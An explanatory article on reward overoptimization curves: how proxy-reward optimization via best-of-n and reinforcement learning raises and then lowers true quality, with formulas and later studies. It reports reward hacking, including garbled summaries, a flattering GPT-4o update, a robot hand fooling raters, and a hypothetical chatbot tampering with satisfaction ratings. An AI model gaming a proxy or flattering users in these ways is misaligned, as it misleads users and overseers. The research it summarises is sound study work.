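# Reward overoptimization curves and how harm scales with optimization pressure

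## What does a reward overoptimization curve measure?

A reward overoptimization curve plots the quality of an AI system's output against how strongly its developers have optimized the system for an imperfect measure of quality. The graph usually has two lines. One shows the imperfect measure, which keeps rising because the developers optimize for it directly. The other shows a better measure that they don't use in the optimization, which rises at first, then flattens, and in many experiments falls. Researchers use "overoptimization" to refer to the stretch where the imperfect measure still rises while the better one falls.

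### A chatbot and its reward model

Suppose developers want a chatbot to give helpful answers. Judging helpfulness is slow and expensive because a person has to read each answer and perhaps check it. So the developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer to a question a numerical score, and the difference between two answers' scores is its estimate of the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. It can then score millions of answers without a person reading them.

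The chatbot is the policy, a term for any rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the developers actually want, and nobody can observe it directly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, likewise assume that the reward encoding people's preferences is unobserved and that developers have only a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons.

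### Applying pressure, and measuring it

The simplest way to get higher-scoring answers is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. For each question, a program draws n answers from the chatbot, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. At n = 1, the user sees an ordinary answer from the chatbot. As n increases, the selected answers have higher proxy scores on average.

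In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This cycle repeats many times, with each change building on the one before, so the chatbot can end up writing answers that the original would practically never have produced. Best-of-n leaves the chatbot unchanged and only picks from answers it would occasionally have written anyway.

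Optimization pressure is how strongly either method selects for a high proxy reward. The usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized chatbot, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means nothing has changed. At 1 nat, a typical answer from the optimized chatbot is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, and at 10 nats, about 22,000 times.

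A blog post by the company OpenAI offers a way to picture this. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a program keeps drawing answers until one lands in some chosen set, and the KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Insisting on an answer from the top thousandth therefore costs log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 is a looser version of the same thing, since the winner usually comes from somewhere near the top thousandth but sometimes from below it. The divergence is accordingly a little smaller:

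KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n−1)/n

Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting chatbot's answers that it outscores. The ranks of the starting chatbot's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

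The formula gives about 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Reaching 20 nats with best-of-n would take about 1.3 billion answers per question. Developers use reinforcement learning when they want more optimization pressure than best-of-n can practically provide.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, selection can at most make the better answer certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is usually true of a chatbot writing paragraphs but not of one answering yes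 or no.

A more serious problem with KL as a yardstick is that its values aren't comparable across optimization methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the paper that made these curves a standard tool, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it again. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without changing the proxy or gold score. A tiny, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. KL still gives tidy curves within a single method.

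### Why researchers expected the curve to bend

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The adage's wording came later, from writers on accounting and audit. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a regularity can collapse into four kinds, which help explain the curves.

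Machine learning researchers ran into the effect for some years before anyone measured it carefully. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an agent that played the video game Pong against a learned reward. When the reward model was trained only on feedback from the beginning of the agent's training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported runs in which agents trained against a frozen reward model, and it plotted the true game score beside the learned reward in the same kind of two-line graph.

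*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest early case, which used human judges. The researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, optimized a series of them to different degrees against one reward model, and paid people to compare the results with summaries written by humans. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, a heavily optimized policy, at a KL of about 250, wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and became stranger as it went on. Its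 summaries of other posts used nearly the same words, including the complaints about stubbornness, though they still conveyed the rough gist.

On ordinary summaries of news articles, the reward model in that project agreed with human labellers about as often as labellers agreed with one another. It did have a known bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edit about three quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored the edit higher less than two thirds of the time. A bias of that size does little damage among ordinary summaries, but it can matter much more once an optimizer searches for summaries that the reward model scores highly.

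Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model improves at the proxy even on fresh examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Adding more test questions scored by the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem, and detecting it requires a different measure.

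Lambert's example of what happens otherwise is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later, because the chatbot had begun to endorse nearly anything users told it. Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had overpowered the main rewards. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and test users preferred it. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked flattery.

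### A gold reward in place of people

Human judgments are expensive to collect, and a full curve needs enough of them at many levels of optimization pressure to detect small differences. A less expensive method is to split the comparison data in half, train a reward model on each half, then train the policy against one model and use the other to check the results. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the two models' scores diverged in such a test, a likely sign that the reward model was easier to exploit at high scores. The paper does not treat the test as conclusive, because two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots.

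Gao and colleagues went further and replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, treating its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot-like policy against a proxy and measured the gold score throughout. Because the gold judge is a program, it can score every answer at every stage.

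They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one and to average zero for the chatbot before optimization. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the chatbot's answers score one standard deviation higher than they did before optimization, and a gold reward below zero means that optimization made the answers worse.

The gold model is itself an imperfect picture of what people want. Gao and colleagues count this as a separate source of overoptimization, which their experiment cannot capture. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. This fooled the people rating it, so a gold reward that matched their ratings perfectly would also have scored it highly. A gold curve measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data. Measuring the gold model's own errors requires other evidence.

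### What "sharp" can mean

Arguments about these curves are often about whether true reward falls sharply, but people use "sharply" in different ways. Some mean that the curve has a turning point, where gold reward stops rising with pressure and starts to fall. Others mean that gold reward falls a long way over a small increase in pressure. Others mean that nobody could have forecast the fall from data gathered at lower pressure. A curve can have any one of these properties without the other two, as some invented scores for the chatbot show.

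Suppose a curve has gold scores of 0, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5 and 3 at 0 through 6 nats. The score peaks between 3 and 4 nats, then falls gradually, and its largest drop (2) is smaller than its largest gain (3). Someone who had stopped measuring at 3 nats could have predicted the decline, because the gains were shrinking by one each time (3, 2, 1) and continuing that pattern gives changes of 0, −1 and −2.

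If optimization pressure makes answers longer and slightly worse from the start, and the app cuts off any answer above a fixed length, the gold score falls slightly with each nat until answers reach the limit. It then drops sharply because users get answers with no endings. This sudden drop is not a turning point, since the score was already falling. An engineer who knew the limit and had plotted length against pressure could have predicted where the drop would happen.

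Or suppose the score falls by 0.1 points per nat for the first 10 nats and by 0.3 points per nat after that, with no earlier sign of the change. The score never changes direction or drops suddenly, but a forecast that extends the trend from the first 10 nats will be 4 points too high at 30 nats.

These properties call for different precautions. If the gold score has a turning point, developers can check the score periodically and stop optimizing in time. A sudden drop can fall between two checks, so developers need more closely spaced checks or a wide margin. If the fall is unpredictable, extrapolation offers no protection, and developers can only learn what happens at high optimization pressure by testing it. Gao and colleagues tested predictability directly by choosing a formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 before extending the experiment to n = 60,000.

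### Who does the optimizing

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both apply optimization to a chatbot from outside. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot's weights are the same at n = 60,000 as at n = 1. The program that picks the highest-scoring response does all the optimizing, so if the chosen responses are long-winded or false, that is not because of any aim the chatbot has. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm does the selecting and changes the chatbot as it goes.

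A system can also do its own optimization. Suppose the developers give the chatbot tools and ask it to raise its users' satisfaction ratings. It lists several plans, predicts how each would affect the ratings, and picks the most promising. This search happens inside the system while it is in use, and one of the plans it finds might be to tamper with the ratings. In their account of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant make a related distinction between a regulator who selects outcomes by a metric and an agent with different goals who knows the metric and works around it.

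Outside optimization pressure may produce a system that does its own searching. But the horizontal axis of an overoptimization curve measures only how far the policy's outputs have moved, so a given number of nats could come from a new verbal habit or a new ability to plan. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They cautioned that more capable systems might do so, and that this could cause abrupt changes that break the trends they had measured.

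Harm might grow smoothly with optimization pressure, or it might set in only past a threshold. If it grows smoothly, the garbled summaries and the flattering chatbot are early points on a curve that leads to worse harm, and developers can measure the curve, extrapolate it and decide how far to go. The consensus recipe, as Aouad and colleagues describe it, follows this approach by fixing a KL budget in advance and keeping the policy within it. If harm sets in past a threshold, a long record of mild failures is weak evidence of safety, and a budget based on that record may be no protection. It would also matter which quantity has the threshold. Some people hold that AI becomes dangerous only when a system pursues goals of its own, in which case evaluators should monitor agency more than KL divergence. If outside pressure on a bad enough proxy can do the damage by itself, a system with no goals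 could be dangerous.

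## What shape did the first measured curves have?

Gao and colleagues found that as optimization pressure increased, gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, with no sudden jumps. A formula with two constants fitted each curve well. The formula lets us calculate how far past the peak a developer could go before losing the whole gain, and how steep the fall can get along the way.

### The experiment

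The policies were GPT-3 language models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Before optimizing them, Gao and colleagues trained them to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The setting and the 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The researchers trained each proxy on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, and dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance.

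For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. They penalized drift from the starting policy in only one set of runs. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence with the standard formula and estimated the average score at every n from a single large pool of answers.

### Two formulas for gold reward

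KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. If a bell curve shifts sideways by one standard deviation, the divergence between the old curve and the new one is 0.5 nats. If it shifts by two, the divergence is 2 nats, so twice the shift gives four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote their formulas in terms of the square root, d = √KL, which grows in proportion to the shift. With gold reward set to zero at the start, the formulas are:

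Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly that rate shrinks. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, gold reward would be 0.75 at d = 1, peak at 1 at d = 2, then fall to 0.75 at d = 3 and 0 at d = 4. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it learned from.

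The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because −log d grows without limit as d shrinks towards zero, which makes the initial gain infinitely steep. The researchers tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixed this problem but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), with a third fitted constant, γ. The best fits had a small γ, and a small power behaves much like a logarithm, so they kept the simpler logarithmic formula. Setting γ = 1 in d(α − βd^γ) gives the best-of-n formula.

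### Where gold reward peaks and where the gain runs out

For best-of-n, gold reward follows R = αd − βd², where d is the square root of KL. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, where gold reward peaks at α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the peak's position, as the maximum score.) Gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d of the peak and four times the KL.

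For reinforcement learning, the gold reward is R = αd − βd log d, which has slope α − β − β log d. It peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β exp(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times the distance at the peak. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL at that point is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

The constants cancel out of both ratios, so the ratios are the same for good and bad proxies. A better proxy can move the peak to a higher KL, but the point where the gain runs out then moves up by the same factor. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. If the formula holds there, the policy would be no better than its starting point at about 74 nats. In the runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly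 in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost its whole gain by about step 2,700.

The table shows how much of the peak gain remains at other levels of KL, according to the formulas. A negative figure means answers score worse than before optimization.

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
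| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 16 | −800% | −155% |

Both curves are flat near the top, so a developer who stops at half or double the ideal KL still gets more than four fifths of the maximum gain.

The formulas also limit how steeply gold reward can fall after its peak. With best-of-n, losing the whole peak gain takes more nats than reaching the peak did. With reinforcement learning, it takes at least 5.4 times as many, and the fall per nat is steepest when the gain reaches zero, then slows. The curves therefore turn down without a sudden drop. They also have no floor, so gold reward keeps falling for as long as optimization continues.

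### How much the smoothness proves

The measured scores closely followed a smooth formula, which is evidence against jumps. However, two features of the experiment would have helped to smooth out any jump.

The curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 and n = 1,000 it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000 an answer about potholes had replaced it, with a gold score of 0.55. For a single question, the gold score jumps up or down whenever a new answer gets the highest proxy score. The smooth decline appears only in the average, which would hide a sudden collapse on a small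 share of prompts.

Best-of-n sampling also smooths the curve, because the winner's rank varies from one draw to the next. A proxy might work perfectly except on the top thousandth of answers by proxy score, all of which are terrible. The chance that the winner is one of those answers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 10% at n = 105 and 90% at n = 2,300. A sudden drop in answer quality would therefore appear as a decline spread over about 3 nats. Reinforcement learning doesn't smooth the curve in this way, since an update can change many answers at once, although PPO's limit on the size of updates works against very abrupt changes. The reinforcement learning curves are therefore better evidence that gold reward falls gradually in this setting.

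### Predicting the curve in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted it to suit the new results.

Although n increased 60-fold, the extrapolation extended d, the variable in the formula, by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The point where best-of-n has lost its whole gain is also out of reach for many proxies. The experiment stopped at 10 nats, so it could include that point only if gold reward peaked below 2.5 nats. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 4 nats, or n of about 150, but the gain doesn't run out until 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per question.

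The researchers tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting its constants to the low-KL part of each curve and extending it to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had chosen the form of the equation after seeing the full curves. The same form later fit data that played no part in that choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It reports that the formula fit the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to reference answers, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

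The standard KL formula for best-of-n is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is much less than one. At n = 60,000, that requires every answer to be much rarer than one in 3.6 billion, and a short answer like "A sponge" may well not be that rare. The true divergence at the largest n could therefore be smaller than the plotted value. The prediction still works if one reads it as a forecast from n directly.

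Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores. They eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and extrapolations were too low at high KL for both methods. This is a problem for developers because the proxy score is the one they can see. Even where the gold curve is regular, they can't confidently forecast the gap between the two scores.

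### Larger proxies and larger policies

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and let only β vary. In both cases β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were more robust to optimization. These regular trends let them predict peak gold scores for proxies of different sizes. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a related effect with human judges. When they used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and lower than with any of their learned reward models.

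The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. If α/β is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. A developer who underestimated β by 20% would calculate α/β as 2.5, place the peak at 20 nats, and set a KL budget almost three times too large. Because the curve is fairly flat around its peak, stopping at 20 nats would still keep 82% of the maximum gain.

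The size of the policy mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy and the 1.2-billion one reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. These results held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion one. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply model the human-written demonstrations better, which would not make it better at exploiting a reward model. Two policies that differ in size by a factor of five are very weak evidence that capability in general has no effect on overoptimization.

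### A threshold in the amount of data

The only sharp change in these results came at about 2,000 training comparisons. Below that number, proxies of every size learned almost nothing, so optimizing against them did little to raise gold reward. Above it, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

To check whether the proxies just needed more training steps, the researchers trained one for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. Its loss on held-out comparisons was 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing, and its gold scores did not improve. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores.

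It's unclear how general the threshold is. Larger proxies did not need much less data to cross it, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say this may be an artefact of their setup. Aouad and colleagues later found that peak gold reward grew smoothly from 600 comparisons to 300,000. In the 2022 experiments, α and β changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Those experiments weakly supported a simpler idea, that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data.

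### A KL penalty worked like stopping early

Developers often try to keep a policy from exploiting the proxy by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs traced the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL on that curve, and the developer could have got the same gold reward by stopping a run with a weaker penalty at that point.

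The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. In replies on the forum LessWrong, Gao and colleagues guessed that this was related to the extra training steps a penalized run needs to reach the same KL. They were less confident in the penalty result than in the rest of the paper. They had seen it again in other environments, but it did not appear under some other training settings.

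### Repeated rounds of feedback

In all these experiments, the proxy stays fixed while the policy's answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Developers can instead periodically pause training, collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the effect of doing this.

Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k, so it contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these, and using log(d/k) = log d − log k, gives:

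R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

For the same total distance d, k rounds gain βd log k over a single round, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula also predicts a peak k times further out and k times higher, which would make repeated feedback very worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, k, because the predicted gain would grow forever and each round would cover a tiny distance, where the underlying formula fails. Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to break down beyond some number of rounds that they could not specify.

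In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats. Overoptimization shrank over later rounds, consistent with the formula. But most of the methods they compared improved little after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

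Wolf and colleagues' most robust method does not match the assumptions behind the formula. It trained each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, so the proxy improved from round to round, and it reset the policy to its starting point each round, so the distances did not accumulate. The method closest to the formula continued each round from the previous round's policy. It did badly, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They found that a policy that had already overoptimized was hard to recover, partly because prolonged training had narrowed the range of answers it gave. Those runs went well past the peak before the new feedback arrived, so stopping each round earlier might work better. Even so, a k-fold improvement looks far too optimistic.

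### Limits of the 2022 results

The largest gap in the experiment is between the gold model and people. Gao and colleagues think this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal for an AI system. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above "A sponge", so a policy that moved from the sponge to the pothole would appear to improve.

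In the version of the paper published in 2023, Gao and colleagues add that synthetic labels give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. Their most encouraging result, the improvement from larger proxies, may therefore come partly from the 3-billion-parameter proxy's similarity to the 6-billion-parameter gold model that labelled its data. A proxy for human judgment lacks this advantage, so its β might fall more slowly as it grows.

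All the measured curves come from the InstructGPT setting, mostly with default PPO settings. The researchers saw similar-looking results in WebGPT, where a language model answers questions by searching the web, but they did not fit the formulas there. Their warning about extrapolating to stronger models also applies, because the curves contain no information about policies that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

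## Does the shape hold for other models, training methods and amounts of data?

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with newer models, with training methods that use no separate reward model, and with correct answers to maths problems as the gold standard. Other curves never fell in the tested range, some fell from the start, and a few stayed flat or dipped before rising. More comparison data raises the peak, but very slowly.

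### More data raises the peak slowly

Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4-billion-parameter chatbot. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n they tried.

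This peak grew roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 1.02, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by another 1.02 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The formula comes from a theoretical model in which each possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of those answers suitable. If a policy has learned from M comparisons and has a KL budget of K nats, its average gain over the starting policy obeys:

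gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain from the data and the gain from the KL budget separately. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gives an average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about N = 2pM answers.

We can bound the best answer's average reward by measuring rewards from their mean and taking any positive number t. The average of e^(t × best reward) is at most the sum of the N separate averages of e^(t × reward), which is N·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the best reward averages at most (log N)/t + tσ²/2. The smallest value of this bound over all t is σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula covers cases where the policy has to fall back on an average answer.

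A standard inequality limits how much a KL budget of K nats can raise the average of any quantity. Here it gives K/t + tσ²/2, the same expression with K in place of log N, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). A budget of K nats allows about as much gain as a free choice among e^K answers, but the data can support a choice among only about 2pM. Once K exceeds about log(2pM), a bigger budget can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM).

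They also constructed a policy that gets close to the bound. It takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair, and picks from the resulting ranking. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the formula, because it compared each answer with only one other and tested the proxies on new prompts. In the theoretical model, the winner of a single comparison is on average 0.56σ better than the mean, however many other pairs the data contain, so the gain would stop growing with M. The growth in the experiment must come from the proxies learning what good answers have in common, which the model represents only through the number p.

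The exact formula is also uncertain. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because, when scaled to agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted statistically significantly better. But when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (95.4% against 95.1%). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for √(log M) in particular.

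Reweighting the 8,192 answers exponentially by proxy score produced the same pattern. This reweighting imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without training a policy.

### A well-calibrated proxy would give a plateau

In this theoretical model, overoptimization never happens if the proxy is ideally calibrated, meaning that each answer's score equals its expected gold reward given the comparison data. Average gold reward then equals average proxy reward under any policy that relies on those data. A larger KL budget allows more policies without ruling any out, so neither the highest achievable proxy reward nor the matching gold reward can fall. The curve rises until the data can't support further improvement, then stays level.

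A fall in gold reward is therefore a sign that the proxy is miscalibrated on the answers that optimization selects. A proxy can be right on average about ordinary answers and still greatly overrate the answers it scores highest. But not every calibration error causes a fall. If a proxy doubled every score, best-of-n would choose the same answers. Gold reward can fall under best-of-n only if some higher-scoring answers are worse, on average, than lower-scoring ones.

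### Training directly on preferences

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before DPO, so the chatbot serves as both the policy and the proxy.

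*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven limits on KL, from loose to tight. GPT-4 provided the gold standard by judging whether the model's summary was better than a human-written one. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose KL limits, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

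The exception was IPO with the largest model, which showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimize almost immediately. In direct methods a larger policy is also a larger proxy, which may explain why size mattered here when the 2022 study found that policy size made little difference. Larger proxies were more robust in that study too.

These results support the hump shape more than any particular equation for it. A quadratic in d (the square root of KL), which is also the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted the win rates about as well as the 2022 reinforcement learning formula did.

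The direct methods can shift probability onto answers nobody has rated without any penalty in the training loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. A chatbot that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore gets the same loss as one that almost always gives C, which is unrated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so most answers are unrated too. In small simulations with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted probability onto unrated answers.

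### How many times can the curve turn?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that best-of-n has at most one turning point for any gold reward with a fixed range. That would leave four possible shapes: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, or a fall then a rise. A developer who sees gold reward rise and then fall would therefore know that it won't recover at larger n, and that there is one best value of n to look for.

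The theorem is false as stated, because the curve can turn twice. For example, gold reward could be 1 for the starting chatbot's answers that rank between the 50th and 80th percentiles by proxy score or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward then rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.39 at n = 2. At n = 25, the winner usually falls between the 80th percentile and the top 0.1%, and the average drops to 0.03. At n = 1,000, the winner is often in the top 0.1%, and the average climbs to 0.63.

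The claim does hold if gold reward has a single peak across proxy ranks. One of Khalaf and colleagues' examples meets this condition by making gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the answer's proxy rank from 0 to 1. The average under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks between n = 12 and n = 13, or about 1.6 nats. It falls back to its n = 1 value at n = 156, about 4.1 nats, which is 2.5 times the KL at the peak. The 2022 formula for best-of-n gives a ratio of four for every proxy, so this curve rises and then falls without fitting the formula.

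Their trained proxies gave more varied results. They used 44-million-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a random 25% of the labels reversed. For each of 800 prompts, they had 12,600 answers, each with a gold score. In many runs, gold reward rose and then fell, and this pattern was more noticeable with noisy labels or less data. In other runs, gold reward fell from the start, so it was best not to optimize the chatbot at all. In some runs with noisy labels, gold reward fell or stayed flat at low and middle values of n, then rose suddenly at high n.

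The late rises are a problem for extrapolation because nothing in the low-n data pointed to them. A late fall could be just as hard to predict if the highest-scoring answers were unusually bad instead of unusually good.

### Finding the turning point in advance

Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that calculates the best n without running best-of-n at every setting. It needs both proxy and gold scores for a sample of answers. From these it estimates how gold reward varies with proxy rank, then finds the n beyond which gold reward stops rising. The sample has to include enough top-ranked answers. Among 10,000 answers to a prompt, only about ten are in the top thousandth, where most best-of-1,000 winners come from.

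Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about finding the turning point. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, they point out that developers may have no way to know it, especially for each prompt. Their analysis starts from ε, the proxy's typical error on the starting chatbot's answers. Best-of-n makes each answer at most n times as probable, so it multiplies the average squared error by at most n, and the typical error among the answers it selects is at most ε√n.

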